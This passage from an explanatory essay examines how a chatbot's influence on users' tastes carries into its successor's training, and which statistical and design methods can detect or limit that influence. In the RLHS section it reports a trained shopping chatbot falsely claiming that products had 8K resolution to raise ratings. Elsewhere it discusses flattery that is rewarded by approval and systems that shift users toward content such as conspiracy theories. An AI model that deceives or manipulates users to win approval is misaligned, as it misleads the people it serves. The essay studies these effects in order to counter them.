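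In one experiment, the old system chose one of ten labels for each picture, and the log recorded only whether the choice was right. The researchers made some labels unsupported by setting the old system's probability of choosing them to zero. Ordinary weighting became less accurate as more labels became unsupported, and much worse when the researchers shifted the reward scale from 0 to 1 to −1 to 0. Forbidding unsupported labels also did badly, probably because it often ruled out the right one.

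Restricting the policy worked well. Accuracy fell only from 88.4% to 84.7% when the share of unsupported labels rose from 43% to 81%. Doubly robust estimation also did well, but it did worse when the reward model had less information about each picture. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the policy.

That advice is sensible for avoiding a bad policy, but it does little to remove inherited influence, because both kinds of restriction keep the successor's outputs close to its predecessor's. If a chatbot never produced clarifying questions, its successor will rarely or never produce them either, and the successor's log will have nearly the same gap.

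*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) argues that a log alone generally can't remove the error, and that developers should try the missing responses on real users. The paper's first algorithm that uses a log relies on it for the responses it covers well and tries only the rest on users. If the log covers 90 of 100 kinds of response, the upper bound on the reward lost by experimenting falls to about a third of what it would be without the log, for the same number of trials. This assumes that users still react to each kind of response as they did when the log was recorded, so a change in tastes would make the logged data out of date.

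Gaps also arise when features usually occur together. If a predecessor's warm answers were always long, we cannot tell from its log whether users liked the warmth or the length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested a case of this with a public dataset of answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated preferences from both scores, trained reward models on samples with different correlations between the scores, and tested the models on pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy fell from 64.5% when the training scores were uncorrelated to 57.8% when the correlation was 0.9. In the full dataset, the correlation was 0.63.

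### Hidden differences between users

A hidden fact about a user can affect both what they ask and how they rate the answer. Statisticians call a hidden common cause like this a confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other people and also prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on their ratings may learn to favour jargon in answers to such questions, even when a worried patient is asking.

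To see how much harm confounding can do, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences. One part contains requests for help, with responses judged for helpfulness, and the other contains attempts to provoke harmful replies, with responses judged for harmlessness. Other researchers had added synthetic judgements of each part by the other standard, which let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often the type of prompt matched the judge's aim, from half the time (no link between them) to always. They trained several reward models on 30,000 comparisons at each setting.

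| Matching prompts in training | Standard model: matching / mismatched test | Redesigned model: matching / mismatched test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% / 60.0% | 66.3% / 63.7% |
| 90% | 64.2% / 55.9% | 68.4% / 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% / 54.9% | 68.4% / 53.5% |

The figures are the percentages of comparisons each model predicted correctly, so guessing would score 50%. The redesigned model has a separate output for each aim, and its training discourages it from using clues about the type of prompt. The redesign helped as long as the training data contained some mismatched examples. When there were none, both models did little better than guessing on mismatched prompts.

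Both models also had access to each judge's aim, which a chat log would not record. The researchers suggest asking users to explain their ratings or inferring what they want from their past conversations. But those conversations would be a poor guide to what people wanted before they used the predecessor.

Confounding can also bias inverse propensity weighting if the predecessor's answers depended on something about its users that the log doesn't record. Suppose half the original users are fans of flattery, who approve of 80% of flattering answers and 40% of plain ones. The other half are sceptics, who approve of 20% of flattering answers and 80% of plain ones. The overall approval rates are 50% for flattering answers and 60% for plain ones, as before.

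A chatbot that remembers its users might flatter fans 90% of the time and sceptics 10% of the time. In the log, flattering answers would have 74% approval and plain ones 76%, because the chatbot mostly gives people what they like. If the developer doesn't know about the memory and uses a propensity of 0.5 for everyone, weighting will leave these figures unchanged. But a successor that flattered everybody would get only 50% approval. Weighting with each user's actual propensity, 0.9 or 0.1, recovers the true rates of 50% for flattering answers and 60% for plain ones. Developers can therefore remove this error if they save the contents of the chatbot's memory, or at least the probabilities that resulted from it.

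### People who are missing from the log

A third possible explanation for the log at the start of this section is that the mix of fans and sceptics changed. Suppose nobody's tastes changed, but two thirds of the sceptics got tired of flattery and left. Three quarters of the remaining users would then be fans, so approval of flattering answers would rise to 65% and approval of plain ones would fall to 50%. The log would show the same figures if the chatbot had changed everyone's tastes.

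Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, show how losing users can mislead a company. They used click records from about 42,000 users to simulate a streaming service that starts showing an advertisement between streams. In the simulation, users click more at first and then lose interest, and some leave because of the advertisements. Clicks rose in the first week, and the estimated long-run effect on clicks per active user was close to zero. But the total value of the users fell, because the service lost all later clicks from those who left.

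A company can count the users who leave by keeping a list of everyone who started using a model, which is easy in a randomised trial. But it won't know how the users who left would have rated later answers. No such list includes people who never tried the chatbot, perhaps because a friend told them it fawned over users.

Users also influence the people around them. Someone who gets effusive comments from a chatbot may start writing them to colleagues who have never used it, and the colleagues may come to expect them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave such spill-over effects to future work. These effects can bias even a randomised trial. If a chatbot raises its users' approval of flattery by 15 points and their friends' approval by 5, a trial with the friends as the comparison group will show an effect of only 10 points. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole schools or workplaces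 to each group, but they need many more participants to do so.

### Which data would separate the explanations?

There are now at least four possible reasons why current users approve of 65% of flattering answers. Other kinds of data would distinguish between them.

| What happened | Approval before the release | Approval now in a random group without the chatbot | Individual users over time |
|---|---|---|---|
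| The chatbot changed people's tastes | 50% | 50% | Approval rises |
| People always felt this way | 65% | 65% | No change |
| Most sceptics left | 50% | 50% | No change in those who stay |
| Something else changed people's tastes | 50% | 65% | Approval rises |

The table assumes that everyone in the comparison group stays in the study and that users do not affect one another. The comparison group and the records of individual users together distinguish all four cases, though no single column does.

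**Randomised responses** show how present users react to each kind of answer, including kinds the predecessor never gave. They do not show how users came to react that way, unless the developer keeps the random assignment going long enough to change how they react. Randomising can also mean deliberately giving some people worse answers. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that a sharp cut-off can sometimes be used instead. For example, if a chatbot switches to a gentler tone whenever a classifier's distress score exceeds 0.5, users who score 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly alike but get different answers. Comparing them shows how the tone affects people near the cut-off, but not people far from it.

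Switching a model's responses back and forth can also show whether the model is changing what people bring to it. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test called CheckerBoard, which divides incoming cases into groups, gives each group a fixed prediction for a while, and then swaps the predictions. If a prediction makes similar cases more common, their numbers should change with the swaps, whereas a trend with an outside cause should not.

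In simulations, the test gave false alarms up to 20% of the time and often missed weak effects when the periods between swaps were short. A chatbot developer could alternate between warm and plain answers to personal questions and check whether the number of such questions changes in response. If the developer switched every week, the test would not detect a taste that takes a year to form.

**Measurements before the release** provide a baseline that shows whether people already felt this way. Researchers still need a comparison group to account for other changes over the same period. If approval of flattery rose from 50% to 65% among users and from 50% to 55% among similar people without the chatbot, the chatbot's effect was 10 points. Researchers can't collect a baseline after the release, and a baseline for the second model in a chain already includes the effects of the first.

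Comparison groups can isolate changes in users especially well if everyone gets the same treatment at the end. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google used this design to study whether people learn to ignore search advertisements. Two random groups saw different advertisements for several months, and then both saw the same ones. Any difference in how often they clicked after that had to come from what they had seen before.

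To get results during those months as well, Google took a new random sample each day from the people who normally saw the old advertisements and showed that sample the new ones for the day. As before, the sample and the long-term group were seeing the same advertisements and differed only in what they had seen previously. In ten such studies, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. Because of these findings, Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

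The same design would work for chatbots. A developer could randomly assign one group of users to a plain-speaking model and another to a flattering one for three months, then give both groups the same mixture of answers. If the groups matched the example, the first would approve of 50% of flattering answers and 60% of plain ones, and the second would approve of 65% and 50%. After applying the weights to each group separately, flattering answers would make up 45% of the first group's approvals and 57% of the second's, so the developer could directly measure the difference, which is 11 points before rounding.

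**Staggered releases** separate the effect of time spent with a model from the effect of the date. If people get a new model in different weeks, the developer can compare those who have had it for a month with those who get it today, while both groups experience the same news and season. Simionato and colleagues combine many such comparisons and give more weight to the more precise ones. In their simulations, this halved the width of the confidence intervals compared with Google's day-by-day method. Departures remain a problem, because the group that has had the model for a month includes only people who stayed. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) adds that if an effect is still rising or falling when an experiment ends, its final size can't be read directly from the results so far.

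Qiu and colleagues argue that AI companies are in the best position to run randomised studies of feedback loops. They suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen volunteers. This would show how the altered answers affect those volunteers, but the researchers would still need to train a successor model to find out whether the effect carries over to it.

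People with no exposure to chatbots are becoming hard to find for any of these studies. Someone who has never used one company's chatbot may well have used another's, and the two may behave similarly. Even people who avoid chatbots read text that chatbots helped to write and work with people who use them. The few who avoid chatbots completely probably differ from everyone else in other ways, so they make a poor comparison group.

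Asking users to give up chatbots for three months wouldn't recreate unexposed people either, because they would start the trial with their existing tastes. This trial would measure how quickly an influence fades, while assigning different models to experienced users would measure the effect of further exposure. Neither can measure the effect of the first models people used, which would require a baseline from before those models or a group that had avoided them by chance.

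### Can successive models reveal the feedback?

Hardt offers a way to measure feedback without any comparison group, by looking at how a chain of models changes. In his recursion, each new model's prediction combines a part of people's reactions that no model influences with an echo of the previous model's prediction. If s is the independent part and f is the rating that a model predicts for flattering answers on a scale of 0 to 100, then without a penalty

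f_{t+1} = s + β f_t

Subtracting this equation from the one for the next round removes s:

f_{t+2} − f_{t+1} = β (f_{t+1} − f_t)

Three successive models are therefore enough to calculate β, the strength of the feedback. If they predict ratings of 30, 38 and 42.8, the changes are 8 and 4.8, so β is 4.8 / 8 = 0.6. The independent part is 38 − 0.6 × 30 = 20, and the predictions will settle at 20 / (1 − 0.6) = 50. Hardt calls this two-step decoding. It works even if the predictions are far from settling, and a developer could use it to jump straight to the end point.

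The calculation assumes that s and β stay the same in every round. The next table shows what happens if one of them changes just before the third model is trained. In each case, the first two predictions are still 30 and 38.

| Change before the third model | Third prediction | Calculated β | Calculated end point | True end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 0.6 | 50 | 50 |
| s rises from 20 to 22 | 44.8 | 0.85 | 83 | 55 |
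| s rises from 20 to 24 | 46.8 | 1.1 | None (endless growth) | 60 |
| β rises from 0.6 to 0.7 | 46.6 | 1.08 | None (endless growth) | 67 |

The true end points assume that nothing changes again. A drift of four points in users' own tastes is enough to make a stable system look explosive, because the method attributes the whole change to feedback. Using more models generally does not help, since each round adds one equation but may also add new values of s and β. If the developer can assume that β is constant and s changes by the same amount each round, four models are enough. But small errors in the predictions then matter even more, and there is no obvious reason why users' tastes would change so regularly.

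Hardt shows that an early model's influence can fade even while people's tastes drift, as long as β stays safely below 1 in every round. This requires the drift to be the same whichever model came first. If the predecessor caused the drift, its influence is hidden in s, which is supposed to be independent of all models.

A comparison group would solve this problem too. If people who had not used the models showed that s had risen to 22 by the third round, the developer could calculate β as (44.8 − 22) / 38, which is 0.6.

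## What else can be done, and which influence should be removed?

Developers can't use logs alone to distinguish a predecessor's effect on its users from tastes those users always had, but they can still limit that effect by changing what they train on and what they reward.

### Choosing reference data

Mixing reference data into every round of training can stop one kind of output from taking over. Wei and colleagues also work out which reference data to add and how much. The developer lists the features the model must keep, sets a minimum for each, and estimates what each kind of example costs to collect. A program then tries different proportions of logs and reference data and finds the cheapest reference set that meets the minimums.

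The calculation assumes the worst about users. If they might never choose a protected kind of output, the reference data must supply the whole minimum. For kinds that do not overlap, the share of the reference data that each protected kind needs is

θ / (1 − η)

where θ is its minimum share of the model's output and η is the share of training data that comes from users' choices. Suppose a chatbot developer wants at least 30% of comments on drafts to be plain. If half the training data come from logs, 60% of the reference data must be plain. If 80% come from logs, the formula gives 150%, so no reference set can guarantee the minimum.

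Wei and colleagues tested the method on their image generator, again with simulated users who preferred aeroplanes. They aimed to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% of the output. Pictures of these four cost 25 to 30 units each, while pictures of aeroplanes and cars cost 1.

| Reference data | Share of training data | Cost per round | Rarest protected kind after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
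| Equal amounts of all ten kinds | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Equal amounts of all ten kinds | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Chosen by the method | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The chosen set met the target with a third less data than the larger balanced set. A balanced set between 50% and 80% might also have met it, but none was tested. The method protects only the kinds of data the developer thinks to list. About 97% of the chosen set consisted of the four protected kinds and the rest was cars, with no birds, cats, deer or dogs.

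GPT-2 was harder to steer. The team wanted world news to make up 15% of its output, but GPT-2 did not reproduce the proportions in its training data, even when all of the data were balanced. So they made world news 40% of the training data, and that still produced only 14.0%. Using balanced reference data for half of the training data produced 12.1% at less than half the cost.

As in the team's other experiments, the simulated users' tastes hardly changed, so a developer cannot use the results to estimate how much reference data would counteract changing tastes. The team ran most settings only once. A chatbot developer would also have to find writers and raters whom earlier models have not changed, or rely on older material that gradually goes out of date.

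### Waiting for the consequences

People often rate advice before they know how it will turn out. Their rating then depends on a prediction, which a model can make more optimistic without improving the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. Another language model played customers who wanted a product with a certain feature, such as 8K screen resolution. Only the chatbot could see the features of the three products on offer. The customer asked about them, bought one or none, and rated the service.

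The researchers scored the customer's real benefit separately. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

When customers judged the service before learning how the purchase turned out, training on their judgements raised satisfaction but made the real benefit negative. In one example, the trained chatbot falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution. When customers instead saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before judging, satisfaction and real benefit both rose, and the chatbot correctly said that no product met the requirement. Chatbots that advised on restaurants and courses showed the same pattern.

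Simulating the outcome avoids a long wait. The simulation can contain errors, but they do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. The developer needs a model that can predict consequences, which is easier for a purchase than for a year of companionship. Liang and colleagues also report better outcomes and higher satisfaction in a study with human participants, but they trained only small models, using feedback from simulated customers.

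Hindsight corrects mistaken expectations but not preference drift. A delay long enough for consequences to appear also gives a chatbot time to change the preferences of the person rating it. The method's mathematics assumes that those preferences are fixed, so a customer who wanted 8K resolution before a purchase still wants it afterwards. But suppose a chatbot praises a weak job application and the applicant is turned down. The applicant may then rate the praise poorly, but may still rate it highly if they have come to enjoy praise for its own sake.

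A developer could ask users to state their aims at the start and later check the outcome against those aims. This would guard against changes in users' aims during the delay, but not against changes that an earlier model had already caused.

### Targets that users do not set

Some targets do not depend on anyone's approval. A coding model's program passes or fails a set of tests regardless of how fond the programmer has become of the model's style. The program that checked puzzle plans for Corrêa and colleagues set this kind of target. Such targets cover a narrow range of tasks, because a program can check whether a plan moves the boxes to the right squares but not whether a letter of condolence is kind.

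Written principles apply more broadly. OpenAI says it starts from its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, and uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach them how to apply it. The Model Spec did not prevent the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI acknowledged that desirable qualities, such as being supportive, can have unintended side effects. If users' ratings determine what "supportive" means in practice, their altered tastes can influence training through those ratings.

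Earlier models may also have influenced the people who write the principles and tests. Opinionated writing assistants have shifted people's views in experiments, so a team that drafts its principles with a chatbot could write some of the chatbot's leanings into them. Engineers who ask a model to write the tests for its successor give it a more direct influence. The size of these effects in practice is unknown. A team could limit them by writing the first draft without AI help. It could also keep old versions so that reviewers can check whether the standards move towards each new model's habits.

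### Giving no credit for changing the user

A developer can also try to remove a model's incentive to change people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to manipulate on purpose. A person's tastes and political beliefs are examples. A path-specific objective counts an action's effects on the reward, except those that pass through the delicate part. It scores an action a by

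U(a, Z(ā))

where U is the total reward and Z(ā) is how the delicate part would have developed if the model had taken a default action, ā, instead.

In the paper's example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but someone is standing in the path. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. With a path-specific objective, the robot calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the robot takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way, because it can respond to changes it had no incentive to cause.

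The same calculation applies to the earlier example, in which flattery beat candour by 60 likes to 52 because ten of its likes came from making users more approving of later replies. A path-specific objective would still count likes on later replies, but would calculate them using the tastes users would have had after candid answers. Flattery would lose those ten likes, and candour would win by 52 to 50.

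To calculate such a score, the developer must know how people's tastes would have developed after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating users under a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how tastes normally change, or treating tastes as fixed.

Experiments can identify these effects over a single step, but identifying them over several steps requires further assumptions. Suppose praise leads a writer to submit a draft early. The submission affects later ratings directly, because the writer stops asking for help with the draft, and also through the writer's tastes, because a rejection may change what kind of comments the writer wants. To separate these two effects, the developer would need ratings from a writer who submitted early because of the praise but had the tastes they would have had without it. No trial can put one person in both situations, so a comparison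 group can show the total effect of praise but not how much of it comes from changes in taste.

Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions of the method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. All three slowed the drift in readers' interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it. None of the methods stopped the drift, because the simulated readers grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests a little.

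Removing the incentive is therefore enough only where unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and consider it hard to prove. Removing the incentive also does not undo inheritance. If a developer freezes users' tastes as they are when the successor's training begins, those tastes include any changes the predecessor caused.

### Eight ways to judge a changing person

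These methods leave the developer to decide which influence is unwelcome. Suppose the predecessor teaches a user statistics, and she comes to prefer careful answers that state their uncertainty over the confident ones she used to like. Other users learn from the same model to enjoy flattery. The predecessor changed how all of them rate answers, and a developer who restored everyone's earlier tastes would undo both changes.

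Carroll and colleagues study this problem with what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- the possible states of the world, s;
- the person's possible cognitive states, θ, which include anything that affects their judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and moods;
- the actions, a, that the AI system can take;
- the probabilities of the next s and θ, given the current ones and the action;
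- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state, where s′ is the next state of the world.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has one fixed reward function. Here, a person in any cognitive state θ can judge every step, including steps that happen when they are in a different state. An AI system influences the person if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

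In one worked example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. Each day, the system either shows him some or does nothing. If it shows him some, he is a conspiracy theorist the next day. Otherwise, he is in his natural state. In his natural state, he gives 10 points to a day without conspiracy theories and −100 to a day with them. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 to a day without them and 100 to a day with them.

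The table applies eight notions of alignment to three days that begin with Bob in his natural state.

| Notion | How it judges the system | Never shown | Always shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By Bob's view on each day | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | By Bob's view at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Initial reward | By Bob's view at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Natural shifts reward | By the views Bob would have had without the system | 30 | −300 |
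| Constrained real-time reward | By Bob's view on each day, with no influence allowed | 30 | Forbidden |
| Myopic reward | By Bob's current view of the next step only | 10 | −100 |
| Privileged reward | By a view chosen as correct, here natural Bob's | 30 | −300 |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob must find the result at least as good as inaction | 30 or −300, depending on the Bob | Forbidden |

Real-time reward favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because two days of enthusiasm outweigh his initial objection. If only two days were counted in total, it would favour leaving him alone, by 20 points to 0. Final reward favours influencing him even over one day, because only the influenced Bob judges the result. Carroll and colleagues consider final reward the closest match to standard RLHF, in which people judge a response after reading it.

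The other six notions don't favour influencing Bob, but several can go wrong in other cases. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when training began, initial reward and myopic reward would both favour showing him more conspiracy content. A developer who trains a successor on ratings from its predecessor's users may be in this position. Collecting new ratings wouldn't help, because Bob would again express a wish for more of that content.

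Judging a system by someone's initial wishes can also lead it to push them away from those wishes. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become a poet, and he then dislikes the life and wishes he could stop. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, because without the system Derek would have kept his ambition and never acted on it. Privileged reward does too if the developer treats the ambitious Derek's wishes as the correct ones. Another weakness of myopic reward is that it favours clickbait that pleases readers once and then disappoints them.

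Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid these outcomes by forbidding a great deal of influence. A tutor or a therapy chatbot is meant to change people, so a rule against any influence would make it nearly useless. ParetoUD allows influence that every version of the person would accept, but when those versions disagree as sharply as the two Bobs do, it may allow only inaction.

The scores also assume that a point from one Bob is worth as much as a point from the other. If natural Bob understood the system and strengthened his objection to −1,000, leaving him alone would earn the most real-time reward over three days. But the conspiracy theorist could inflate his ratings too.

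No formula based only on these numbers can determine which influence should be removed. Carroll and colleagues give the same numbers as Bob's to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she does not want now but will be glad of once she has energy. Many people would protect Bob from the influence but allow it for Diana, although others would call the nudge paternalistic. These examples prove that each notion can fail, but not that it would fail often with real users.

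### Keeping influence or restoring earlier tastes

For the chatbot that taught people to enjoy flattery, how often the successor flatters depends on the choice of baseline. With weighted training, users' present tastes led to flattery in 57% of answers, and their original tastes led to 45%. If similar people without the chatbot now approved of 55% of flattering answers and 55% of plain ones, training on their tastes would lead to 50%.

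The best reason to keep some inherited influence is that experience can improve people's judgement. People can only guess what they will want from a chatbot until they use it. With experience, they learn where it helps and where it fails, and their needs may change as they take on new kinds of work with it. Their reactions can also expose designers' mistakes, as when falling engagement alerted Meta that its model used too many emojis. Schools, advertisers and other software had already shaped people's tastes before the release, so a developer who restored those tastes would discard real learning without recovering preferences free of influence.

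But this argument supports keeping only some of the changes that present users approve of. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users approved of some conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs. A developer therefore needs evidence other than approval. The statistics student could show that she now makes better forecasts or catches more errors. Researchers could test whether writers who receive flattering comments later write better drafts. The argument from learning offers little guidance on tastes that can't be tested this way, such as a liking for a warm tone.

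On the other side, a company should not be able to justify its model's effect on people by pointing to approval that the model produced. If it could, the models that changed people most might have the best records, and each successor could start from users whose tastes had shifted a little further. Only tastes from before the first release are unaffected by any model in the chain. Inherited influence may also be unfair to newcomers, because many of a successor's users will never have used its predecessor but will get answers fitted to the altered tastes of people who did.

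Users' earlier preferences can still be a bad guide. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Charlie, who endorses unhealthy ways of thinking when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. A model trained to satisfy those preferences might keep encouraging this thinking when he would otherwise have begun to question it. Reverting a model also doesn't reverse its effects on users, so OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o did nothing in itself for anyone the update had already affected. A successor that suddenly becomes plain-spoken will also influence people in its own way.

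The newcomers' complaint remains unanswered, and it is a good reason to treat a model's default behaviour differently from personal settings. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would let people choose from several default personalities. Someone who has come to like warm answers could keep them, while the developer based the standard version on reference data or written principles. The predecessor's influence would be limited to the people who already had it. This would not resolve Bob's case, because he would choose the conspiracy theories once he had become a conspiracy theorist, and the developer would still have to decide whether to provide them.
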